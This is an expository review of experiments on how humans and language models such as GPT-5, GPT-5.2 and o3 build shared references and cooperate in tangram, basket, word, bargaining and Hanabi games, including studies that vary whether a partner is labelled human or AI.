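For a second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They tested the prompt in trial games between copies of GPT-5 and revised it until the messages looked like people's. The description of a figure might start as "leaping dancer" with details of the head, arms and legs, and end as just "leaping dancer".

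They then compared 32 human-human pairs with 39 human-AI pairs for each of the two prompts. Human-AI pairs with the new prompt sent messages about as long as human pairs did (*p* = 0.118) and used a similar mix of analogy and geometry. They were a little more accurate than pairs with the original prompt (*p* = 0.04). But human pairs were far more accurate (*p* < 0.001), and their wording overlapped more from block to block (*p* = 0.004).

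The length and style of GPT-5's messages therefore explain only a small part of the mixed pairs' difficulty. Jones and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and people see different likenesses in the same figure, much as the two players in the game with blue and green shapes reason correctly but find different objects eye-catching. GPT-5 might also see tangrams poorly, since in the first experiment it began no better with a copy of itself than with a person. The prompt could have contributed as well, because it was revised in AI-AI games, which favours wording that works between copies. AI pairs with the final version were indeed accurate, brief and consistent.

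After the game, players guessed whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first experiment, 83% of those who had played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who had played with a person. In the second, 84% of players with a human partner believed their partner was human, compared with 12% of those with GPT-5 using the original prompt and 59% of those with GPT-5 using the humanlike prompt. Players evidently judged by style, since most took GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt for a person even though it was still much harder to understand than one. Because players guessed only after the game, it is unclear whether suspecting an AI changed how they played. To test that, researchers would have to decide what players are told about their partner.

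### Baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng and colleagues replaced the tangrams with photographs of baskets and let the partners chat freely. The director saw 12 baskets in a numbered order, and the matcher had to reproduce that order from a larger set. (The paper's text gives four extra baskets, but its picture shows six.) The pair did this four times with the same baskets in different orders, keeping the same roles throughout. The human players, recruited through the online platform Prolific, knew their partner would be a person or an AI but not which.

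Fixed roles let the researchers study the model as a describer and as an interpreter separately. They used GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning switched off so that it would answer at close to conversational speed.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
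| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 | −25 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 | +11 (not significant) |

Only the human pairs became more accurate. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" for an awkward basket by the third round, and another referred to a basket as the one they had worked hard on last time. The AI pairs started out the most accurate, at 92.2%, but fell to 90.1%, 84.4% and then 76.6%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. The matcher would repeat the director's full description and ask for confirmation, even when the basket was unmistakable.

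When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell sharply, partly because the pair failed to agree on names and partly because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. In one game it described a basket shaped like a cat's head when the target was a plain bucket. The person placed the basket it described and so got the position wrong. In the next round it described a basket that the person had already placed, and when told so, it replied that this was fine. These are serious faults in a partner, but the accuracy score is the same whether the matcher misreads a good description or understands a description of the wrong basket.

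When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair talked more than in any other condition, and the person did much of the adapting. One director kept calling a basket "the front-facing rabbit", while GPT-5.2 kept asking whether it had little feet. By the third round, the director was mentioning the feet unprompted. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with a human partner rated that partner's adaptability at about 4.7, while people with GPT-5.2 rated it at 2.7.

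Zeng and colleagues checked whether the AI pairs' decline depended on the set-up, with no more than two games per variation. A simpler prompt gave a similar fall, from 100% to 75%. With reasoning switched on, the pairs finished at between 92% and 100%:

| GPT-5.2 with a copy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (18 pairs) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
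| Low reasoning | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

They conclude that these pairs show no sign of building common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily. But it is hard for accuracy to rise steadily when a pair starts with at most one basket out of place. There are too few results to show that reasoning prevents the decline, but they make it risky to describe the decline as a general property of AI pairs.

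Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% regardless of which one directed. When GPT-5.2 directed and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched, the pair fell from 25% to 8.3%; with the roles reversed, it rose from 33.3% to 62.5%. One or two games are too few to rank these pairings, but they suggest that a model's own copy is an unusually easy partner here, as it was for many Hanabi agents.

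### One task, two prompts

The two studies seemed to contradict each other. AI pairs improved to near perfection with tangrams but got worse with baskets, and GPT-5 could learn to be brief while GPT-5.2 apparently could not. Members of both teams therefore ran a joint experiment, which Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*.

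| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Joint experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures to describe | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets | 12 baskets |
| Times through the set | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed | Fixed |
| Communication | One message per turn | Free chat | Free chat |
| Models | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Model keeps them | Model loses them | Model keeps them |
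| Pairs | Human-human, human-AI, AI-AI | The same, with each role separate | AI-AI only |

The joint experiment compared two styles of prompt. The implicit prompt, adapted from the basket study, gives a general principle: be concise but informative, and prefer short turns. The model has to work out that a familiar basket needs fewer words. The explicit prompt, adapted from the humanlike prompt, requires descriptions to be "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and only one or two words long in later rounds. It also states that the partner has to wait half a second for every character.

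Each combination of prompt and model played ten games, 40 in all:

| Prompt | Words per round, GPT-5.2 | Words per round, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 1,251 | 710 |
| Explicit | About 465 | About 173 |

With the implicit prompt, both models reused their earlier descriptions but kept nearly all the detail. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 cut its descriptions of the whole set from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three words per basket, using labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By then its wording had stopped changing, with an overlap of 1.00, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 lost slightly more accuracy as its descriptions got shorter, ending at 92.5%. Some labels were stable but useless, such as "dark round basket", because the set had several dark round baskets.

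Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies got different results because of their prompts, rather than the pictures or the model version. Their conclusion is convincing for message length. Even in the tangram study, GPT-5 cut its messages by only two words out of 58 until the prompt called for shorter ones. The models can be brief, but when asked to be "concise but informative", they do not infer that a partner who already knows the basket needs only a name. People in these games shorten their descriptions without being told to. In Decrypto, by contrast, hundreds of prompt rewordings barely changed how long the games lasted, probably because none of them told the model to play differently.

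The prompt does not explain why accuracy fell in the earlier basket study, because AI pairs in the joint experiment were highly accurate with both prompts, including the implicit one. A more likely cause is that in the earlier study, GPT-5.2 kept the text of past rounds but not their pictures. It could read that the pair had once talked about a boxy picnic basket, but could no longer see which basket that was. In the joint experiment, every past round stayed in view with its pictures and with the mistakes marked, as a person might remember them. The researchers also corrected other parts of their program and showed the matcher its progress as a picture rather than as text. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unknown how much each one contributed.

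The prompts also differed in more than their advice on length. The implicit prompt listed shape, size, material, handles, colour and texture as features to consider, asked the director to encourage confirmations, and required the model to write down likely confusions before each message, all of which invite longer conversations. Zeng, Paige and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the instruction to be brief. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether a person would understand "bunny red eye" on first reading. With the humanlike prompt, copies of GPT-5 had already settled on short, stable names with each other, but people kept misunderstanding the model.

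### Real partners and shuffled ones

High overlap is weak evidence of agreement if any two players would have used the same words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* tests for this by creating pseudo-pairs of players who never played together. It takes one round from each of two real pairs describing the same figure at about the same point in the game, then compares one player's words from the first round with the other player's words from the second. Both players have experience with the figure but not with each other, so overlap should drop in the pseudo-pairs if it comes from a shared history.

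The human games came from an existing collection in which 42 pairs talked aloud about a board of 20 coloured tangrams. For the AI games, 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies played the same game in writing. A model cannot click on a figure, so each figure had a two-letter tag, and the game ended if the director revealed the tag. This made the AI games much shorter, averaging about 20 rounds compared with 78 for people.

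Human partners took 3.9 turns per correct choice over their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session. Their descriptions shrank to about 30% of the original length. GPT-5 pairs took about two turns throughout and kept descriptions at about 90% of their starting length. They were right in 95% of rounds, but made more errors as the game went on.

To measure overlap, the researchers looked for turns containing at least one phrase, or a close variant of it, that both partners had used:

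| | Real pairs | Pseudo-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | About one turn in five | Rare; 14 shared phrases in all 21 pseudo-pairs |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% of turns | 98.2% of turns |

For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared phrase were almost seven times higher with a real partner than with a swapped one, while swapping the partner made no detectable difference for GPT-5. A high overlap score between copies of a model is therefore no evidence that they have reached an agreement. The overlap that Jones and colleagues found in AI pairs also needs to be checked against swapped partners.

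The test is weaker evidence that GPT-5 forms no agreements at all. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every turn would contain some shared phrase, and a score of 98% has almost no room to rise. A more sensitive count of how much the partners reused over time showed slightly more reuse in real AI pairs than in pseudo-pairs. The matching rules also made overlap more likely in GPT-5's pseudo-pairs, which always described the same piece, whereas human pseudo-pairs could describe pieces with the same outline but different colours or sizes.

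Swapping one copy of GPT-5 for another also barely changes the partner. If every copy tends to propose the same name and accept it from others, the pairs will agree, and shuffling them will change nothing. The shuffled comparison would be more informative for human-AI pairs, which this study did not include. The AI pairs also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions, because a figure came up 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. But people had already begun to shorten theirs by the second mention, and GPT-5 had barely done so.

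Results for other AI pairs are mixed too. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* tests five vision models over six rounds. According to *TRACE* (2026), human pairs in that study improved from 78% to 96% accuracy, while AI pairs did not form conventions to a comparable extent. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, so the near-perfect performance of AI pairs in Jones and colleagues' study may partly reflect a more capable model.

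### Training a model to use fewer words

Researchers can train a model to produce short descriptions instead of asking for them in the prompt. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their training examples from television scripts. A program found places where a character mentioned something in full and someone later referred to it more briefly. The models learned to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for the later one. The preference for a full first mention matters because a model that learned only to be brief might use a nickname its partner had not yet learned.

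Researchers tested Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on a word game in which each model had to describe four everyday objects six times each, without naming them, while another language model guessed. Before training, neither model's messages got shorter as the game went on. After training, Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama by 14%. People's messages ended at 17 characters. The training used no examples of such games, so the models had learned something more general than one task.

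That human figure excludes 35.5% of the 200 games with human speakers, which Hua and colleagues set aside because the speaker kept changing the description. They think these speakers misread the instructions as asking for a new description every time. This may be right, but speakers also kept changing their descriptions in 31% of games in a smaller trial with human listeners. Most people, but not all, therefore settle on shorter and steadier descriptions, and a benchmark that excludes the rest sets a higher bar than an ordinary stranger would.

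In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used no human conversations for this training. They had a Gemma speaker repeatedly describe one of four images to a Gemma listener. The speaker produced four possible descriptions for each turn, and the training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood over any that were longer or that failed. If descriptions of 12, 9 and 7 words succeeded and one of 3 words failed, the speaker would learn to prefer the 7-word description.

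Unlike the tests that paired models only with models, this one ended with people. Listeners recruited online played 246 games with the trained speaker or with speakers trained differently:

| Pictures | Message length over the game | Listeners' success over the game | Response time by the fourth repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 41% shorter | About 15% higher | 52% faster |
| Tangrams | 29% shorter | 27% higher | 35% faster |

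Listeners responded faster partly because they had less to read, since the clock started when the description appeared. But they also chose correctly more often from fewer words, which matches the classic human result, here with a model as the director.

Rewarding a speaker only for success or only for brevity did not work. The speaker trained for success alone was understood more often, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. When the speaker was trained for brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than chance. This fits the account of how people play the game, in which partners shorten their descriptions because words take effort and keep what works because mistakes take more.

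Here, an AI's practice with another AI benefited people, whereas in GuessWhich it brought no measurable benefit. One likely reason is that only the speaker learned during the practice games. The listener had already learned from captions and descriptions written by people and then stayed fixed, so the two programs could not develop a code of their own. The human test was also easier than the tangram game with GPT-5. Human listeners chose among four images instead of ten and never had to describe anything, so we don't know whether the trained model would understand a name that a person proposed.

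### A puzzle with and without a view of the work

Poelitz and colleagues designed a puzzle in which the partners have to keep track of what they have built, whereas the matcher in the games above only has to pick out a picture. A Helper sees an arrangement of four patterned tiles and instructs a Worker, who has 24 tiles to choose from. After a practice puzzle, the pair works through four puzzles that use the same four tiles in different arrangements. The Helper could see the Worker's progress in half the pairs and only the chat in the other half. Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helpers and half as Workers.

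Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the work (*p* < 0.001), as studies of human pairs have also found. But pairs did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without the shared view, and the small set of phrases that both partners used for the tiles shrank, significantly so when the view was shared. GPT-4.1 kept saying "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would soon say "the checkerboard". Poelitz and colleagues did not test human pairs, and much of the earlier research used speech, so their comparison with people is indirect.

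Some pairs did settle on shared names, which came from the model's code. GPT-4.1 moved tiles by writing code that gave each one a number, and it sometimes mentioned these numbers in the chat. People who could not see the model's work began to use them too, writing "ID16" instead of a description. Some asked the model for a list of numbers and tiles, and others tried to remember them. This would pass for successful entrainment in a count of shared words, but people had adopted labels that suited the program, much as the basket director adopted the rabbit's little feet, and they had to memorise the numbers.

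These pairs asked fewer questions and corrected each other less, although people usually do more of both when they cannot see what a partner is doing. GPT-4.1 tended to accept whatever it read, and when a person asked whether a tile was in the right place, it sometimes replied with the next instruction instead of answering. It also failed to carry corrections from one puzzle to the next. One Helper told it to turn a cream tile by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when that tile came up in the next puzzle.

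## Experiments that change what players are told about their partner

When people do worse with an AI partner than with a human one, they may be reacting to how it plays or to the belief that it is an AI. In the tangram game, players formed that belief from GPT-5's messages, so a change in its style could affect both. Experimenters can separate the two by choosing the actual partner and the partner label independently:

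| | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | A correctly labelled person | A person passed off as an AI |
| AI partner | An AI passed off as a person | A correctly labelled AI |

Cells in the same row differ only in the label, and cells in the same column differ only in the partner. Comparing correctly labelled people with correctly labelled AI agents changes both at once. Suppose pairs average 20 points with the people and 14 with the agents. If they average 18 with an AI passed off as a person, the AI's play lowers the score by 2 points and the AI label lowers it by another 4. If they average 15, the play lowers it by 5 and the label by 1. The remaining cell, a person passed off as an AI, shows whether the label lowers scores as much when the partner is human. If pairs still average 20 there, the label lowers scores only when the partner really is an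 AI, so no single number describes its effect.

### Ratings and results in word-guessing games

In 2020, 164 people on Mechanical Turk played a cooperative word-association game, some believing their partner was a person and others believing it was an AI. Those who believed they had a human partner rated it as more likeable, intelligent and creative, and felt more rapport with it. The two groups did not differ in win rate or number of turns. A benchmark would therefore have found an advantage for "human" partners if it used ratings but not if it used wins.

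A follow-up with 199 people, *Effects of Communication Directionality and AI Agent Differences in Human-AI Interaction* (2021), also varied the AI agent and whether the person led or responded. The bias against partners believed to be AI changed with both. This time both ratings and game outcomes differed across conditions, so a label may sometimes affect the score.

People who are told their partner is an AI still have to imagine what it can do. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues studied this in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, using Passcode, a game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. Everyone played with an AI agent called WordBot, so the study cannot measure the effect of labelling a partner as an AI. Eleven people played both roles in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Another 89 played online as guessers, with up to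 five guesses per word, and then answered questions about how WordBot worked.

WordBot kept no memory of earlier games and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess. Online players who won less often were more inclined to believe that it remembered earlier games and adjusted its hints after wrong guesses. Playing ten games instead of five made no significant difference to people's answers. Accurate beliefs about WordBot may have helped people win, or losing may have led them to invent explanations for its hints, such as "USA" and "plant" for "Paris".

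These beliefs can change what a hint means to the person who receives it, because a pragmatic listener's inference depends on what sort of speaker they have in mind. One laboratory player objected that nobody would hint "give" for "marriage", and another replied that a bot might.

### A word game that filled all four cells

Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, ran the complete two-by-two design. In their game, two players each write a word, see both words at the same time, and try to write the same word on a later turn without repeating any already used. They lose if they haven't matched after 16 turns. In one game, a person began with "sunshine" and OpenAI's GPT-4o with "cellar", and both wrote "door" on the seventh turn.

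Twenty people were to play four games in each cell, in random order. After exclusions, the results were:

| Actual partner | Label | Valid games | Success rate | Average turns in successful games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 50 | 76% | 6.8 |
| Human | AI | 39 | 79% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | Human | 67 | 67% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | AI | 72 | 75% | 8.5 |

Success rates did not differ significantly. Successful pairs took about two turns longer with GPT-4o than with a human partner (*p* < 0.01), regardless of how the partner was labeled. The label made no significant difference with either partner (*p* = 0.27 for human partners and 0.64 for GPT-4o).

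Cazalets and colleagues also used a database of word associations to measure how closely each word related to the previous ones. People moved less towards their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o (*p* < 0.001), again regardless of the label. The researchers suggest that people may have stayed near their own word because GPT-4o moved further towards it than a human would. If so, people's words should have been closer to their own previous word with GPT-4o, but the study detected no such difference. People's reports of their partner's strategy also did not differ between GPT-4o and human partners, so they may not have noticed why they played differently.

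The experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of the partner than for the absence of a label effect. With so few people, it could easily have missed a real difference of half a turn. The table may also contain fewer independent observations than entries. Twenty people who each play eight games with one another can produce only 80 separate games, so the 89 human-human entries probably include some games twice, once for each player.

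Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, reports two experiments in which the partner's label clearly affected how close people felt to it. The 492 participants had online conversations designed to build closeness quickly, with replies written in advance by either people or a language model. When labelled human, the model created more closeness than the human partners did in emotionally engaging conversations, apparently because its replies contained more self-disclosure. The AI label reduced closeness without eliminating it, and Kleinert suggests that people were less motivated to engage. Because the replies were fixed, the label could affect only the participants. In a live game, a player who makes less effort because of the label may lead the partner to play differently too, and the measured effect includes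 both changes.

### Why benchmarks leave cells empty

Most human-AI benchmarks use only the condition in which players are correctly told that their partner is an AI. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, for example, players knew they were playing with an AI. This is enough to compare two agents if people hold the same beliefs about both, but not to measure how much of a poor result comes from the label.

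In the Hanabi study, people preferred a rule-based agent to one that had learned the game. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, strange or seemingly illogical moves did the most to break people's trust in their AI teammate. People might have forgiven the same moves from a person, or looked for a clever reason behind them, but the study could not test this because it did not present the same agent as human.

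Filling the other cells is difficult. A human partner has to be online at the same time as the participant, and if one person leaves, that can spoil the game for everyone else. The two mislabelled cells also require researchers to deceive participants, which calls for ethical review and an explanation afterwards.

### Bargaining with people labelled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, in which groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. All the players were human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know which label the others saw for them.

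Each player proposed a division by choosing a cell on a triangular grid. Any two players could make a deal by staying on the same cell for ten seconds, even if it left the third with nothing. All three could also agree on a division. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Players received a bonus based on one randomly chosen round.

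The analysis included 2,234 people from 776 groups. In groups with both labels, the averages were:

| | Players labelled human | Players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which they were part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Payoff per round when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less than other players. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and a statistical model estimated it at 15.0 pence per round (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 18.8). Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion from deals. If players labelled AI had joined deals as often as the others (88.2% of the time) but still averaged £0.873 when included, they would have averaged £0.77 overall, which leaves most of the gap.

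The difference appeared in the first offers. When players who appeared as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. Players who appeared as AI offered 3.23 and 2.58, respectively.

In half the design, participants were told that the AI players were independent agents, and in the other half that a person had delegated the decisions to them. The gap was 16.0 pence when the AI was described as independent and 14.8 pence when it was described as acting for a person. Being told about the person did not clearly reduce the gap, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small reduction.

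The 18% penalty may not carry over to a cooperative benchmark. Players who bargain compete for the same points, whereas Hanabi partners share one score and neither can gain by giving the other less. In the bargaining experiment, the closest equivalent to a shared score is what the whole group earned. Groups in which everyone appeared as human averaged £0.805 per player per round, compared with £0.768 in groups where everyone appeared as AI, a difference of less than 5%. The labels in mixed groups apparently affected how players divided the money more than how much there was to divide.

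The gap also showed no clear change over the ten rounds, but a person made every move, so players had no AI behaviour to learn about. With a real AI partner, people might come to trust or distrust it based on how it plays. Godazgar and colleagues cite research on partner choice in which the effect of disclosing an AI's identity changed with experience.

### The same cooperation rate for different reasons

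In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people played the game with partners labelled by gender and as either humans or AI bots. Participants made their own choice and predicted their partner's.

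They cooperated with 52% of partners labelled human and 49% of those labelled AI, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.138). Their reasons for defecting differed more. Someone who defects while expecting the partner to defect may only be avoiding a loss, whereas someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner. Exploitation made up 29.5% of defections against "humans" and 40.6% against "AI" (*p* < 0.0001). Combining these figures with the cooperation rates gives the shares of all choices:

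| Choice | Partner labelled human | Partner labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 52% | 49% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 34% | 30% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 14% | 21% |

The AI label was thus associated with less distrust and more exploitation, and their effects on the cooperation rate nearly cancelled out. Only distrust has an obvious counterpart in a game with a shared score, such as Hanabi, where a player might not act on a hint for fear that the partner has made a mistake but would gain nothing by exploiting the partner. The two experiments are good evidence that people competing for a reward treat a partner labelled AI differently, but they offer little guidance on the size or even the direction of an effect in a cooperative benchmark.

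### When nobody mentions a label

Players who are not told whether their partner is a human or an AI may still form a belief about it. In a 2019 Hanabi experiment by Liang, Proft and colleagues, 41% of people thought an AI teammate that used implied meanings was human, compared with 24% for one that did not. An agent that is better at using implied meanings may therefore also benefit from seeming human.

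People's guesses can also be almost worthless. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in text chats where groups of three ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote creatively. Some groups had no AI agents, some had one and some had two. Afterwards, 786 people made 1,572 judgements about their teammates:

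| Actual teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) |
| Human | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) |

Yan and colleagues summarise these judgements with a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of AI teammates that people judged to be AI, *F* is the share of human teammates that they judged to be AI, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. If people cannot tell AI teammates from human ones, the two shares are equal and *d′* is 0. An *H* of 69% and an *F* of 31% would give a *d′* of about 1. The actual shares give a *d′* of 0.12, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

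In groups with two people and one AI agent, a program that analysed the wording and timing of the conversations identified the agent 95% of the time. People tended to misinterpret at least one clue. They were less likely to suspect teammates with a conversational style, even though that style was a strong sign of AI in these groups.

Whether players can tell that their partner is an AI depends on the agent and the task. In the tangram study by Jones and colleagues, most players recognised GPT-5 as an AI until a humanlike prompt changed its style. The prompt therefore changed both how the partner behaved and what players believed it was. Some of the small improvement in accuracy could have come from people making more effort with a partner they believed was human.

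### Disclosure, concealment and deception

Telling participants truthfully that their partner is an AI suits a benchmark for products whose users will know they are working with one. Participants' expectations of AI then affect the results, as they would in real use. Because those expectations change, the results also depend on when and where the researchers recruited participants. If the aim is to explain why human-AI pairs do worse than human-human pairs, disclosure makes the cause harder to identify, because the two kinds of pairs then differ in what participants are told about their partner as well as in who the partner is.

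When partners' identities are hidden, players are told the same thing about every partner. In the Hanabi games, random usernames hid whether a partner was a human expert or an agent. But players may still form different beliefs about different partners, and leaving out the label may affect how they play. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people who were unsure whether an automated program was making the decisions behaved normally, while those who knew that AI was involved trusted and cooperated less. A test without labels may therefore overstate how well an agent would do once people know what it is.

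Asking players after the game whether their partner was an AI helps to reveal what they believed, but cannot show how the belief affected them. In the group chats, people's judgements followed how human and trustworthy a teammate had seemed, rather than the features that actually identified AI. A player may likewise decide that a partner was an AI because the game went badly. If researchers then compare players who guessed "AI" with those who guessed "human", the belief will seem to have lowered the score even if it had no effect.

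Deceiving players about their partner lets researchers assign beliefs at random, but only if the players believe what they are told. In the bargaining experiment, 9.2% of those who answered a final question said they had doubted that the opponents shown as AI were AI. Players in that experiment communicated only by moving on a grid, and the rate might have been higher if they had been able to talk. Tangram players would have found it hard to believe that GPT-5 with its original prompt was human. Removing the doubters would not solve the problem, because the remaining players would disproportionately be those whose games happened to look human.

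Researchers can avoid falsely labeling a player's partner by telling players the odds that the partner is a person or an AI agent. In one version of a test, nine out of ten partners would be people, and in another, nine out of ten would be AI agents. Players would know the true proportion but not which kind of partner they had. Both kinds of partner would then appear under both expectations, although researchers would need many more games to collect enough data on the rarer combinations.

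## What the model is told: help in the prompt and facts about the partner

A language model's only information about the current game is what its prompt contains. The experimenter therefore decides what the model is told about its partner and how much remembering and reasoning is left to the model. In the basket game, a prompt demanding brevity was enough to make a wordy model concise. Two studies from 2026 show how much such choices can change results in Hanabi and the cat-and-dog game.

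### Three levels of help in Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. It gave the models three levels of help, called Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft.

Suppose every pile except red already has its 1, and Ben knows from a hint that one of his cards is a 1. He should play it only if it is red. A partner then hints "red", which identifies two of Ben's other cards but not this one. The card is therefore not the red 1, and playing it would lose the team a life.

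Under Watson, Ben reads in the prompt that the card is a 1 but not that the "red" hint did not apply to it, so he cannot rule out the red 1. Under Sherlock, the game software lists what each card could still be. Ben reads that this one is a yellow, green, blue or white 1, and only has to compare that list with the piles. Under Mycroft, Ben has to work out for himself that the card is not red and write this down. On later turns he gets his own notes back, and he has to update them whenever his cards change position.

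| Level | What the prompt supplies | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The colours and ranks that hints have directly shown, for the model's own cards and its partners' | Choose moves without knowing what the hints ruled out |
| Sherlock | The same, plus every colour and rank each card could still be, strategy advice and a procedure for estimating probabilities | Allow for discarded and visible cards, interpret hints and choose moves |
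| Mycroft | What hints have directly shown about the model's own cards, plus its notes from its previous turn | Work out and remember what every player knows, interpret hints and choose moves |

Even Watson therefore leaves some abilities untested. The model does not have to remember hints or work out what its partners know about their own cards, although tracking a partner's knowledge is one of the main reasons researchers use Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues included the partners' knowledge because models without it gave hints that repeated what a partner already knew. Sherlock also removes the need to eliminate possibilities, and its strategy advice makes it harder to tell what the model already knew about Hanabi. Mycroft puts memory and elimination back into the test.

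### Scores at each level

Every model played ten games at each team size, with the same ten shuffles. The table gives the highest average any model reached. Ramesh and colleagues ran Mycroft only with the strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Level | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 15.9 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
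| Sherlock | 17.6 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| Mycroft | 16.3 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 14.7 |

OpenAI's o3 earned most of these scores. Under Sherlock, xAI's Grok-3 Mini did best with three and four players. Reasoning models generally averaged above 13 points under Watson, while other models averaged below 10.

Ramesh and colleagues summarise the best models as scoring about 15 of 25, compared with more than 20 for expert players. Elsewhere they put experienced players at roughly 18 to 23. They also collected 80,699 scores that people had logged on the website BoardGameGeek, and found that the best models roughly reached the lower quartile, the score that three-quarters of the human games equalled or beat. (Another passage in the paper places the models at the 75th percentile, which doesn't fit these data.)

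Ramesh and colleagues used partial scoring, which favours the models in comparisons with agents tested under strict scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out, whereas Grok-3 Mini rarely lost lives. Strict scoring would therefore have lowered Gemini's average more than Grok's. It is still fairly safe to conclude that these models trail strong players, because they did so even with partial scoring and computed deductions.

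### Why scores with and without help are not comparable

A Sherlock score measures a model and a piece of software together. That is a reasonable test of a product that would include the software, but most people who play Hanabi at a table have to make the same deductions in their heads. The effect of the help also depends on the model, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points from Watson to Sherlock and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, but o4-mini gained only 0.6. Nearly all the models without step-by-step reasoning got worse. The GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1. Ramesh and colleagues found that these weaker models could follow a simple instruction, such as always making the safe move, but often became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities.

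The change from Sherlock to Mycroft affected the models just as unevenly. Averaged over the team sizes, o3 lost about 1.2 points, Grok-3 Mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.7 each. o4-mini was about a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro under Watson and about a point behind it under Mycroft. A difference that small could be chance, but it shows how the level of help can reverse a ranking.

Poor record-keeping probably explains much of the loss under Mycroft. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare the players' notes from five games with the correct deductions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3 Mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's own scored 0.25. So o4-mini evidently did not favour its own notes, but its scores may not be very reliable either.

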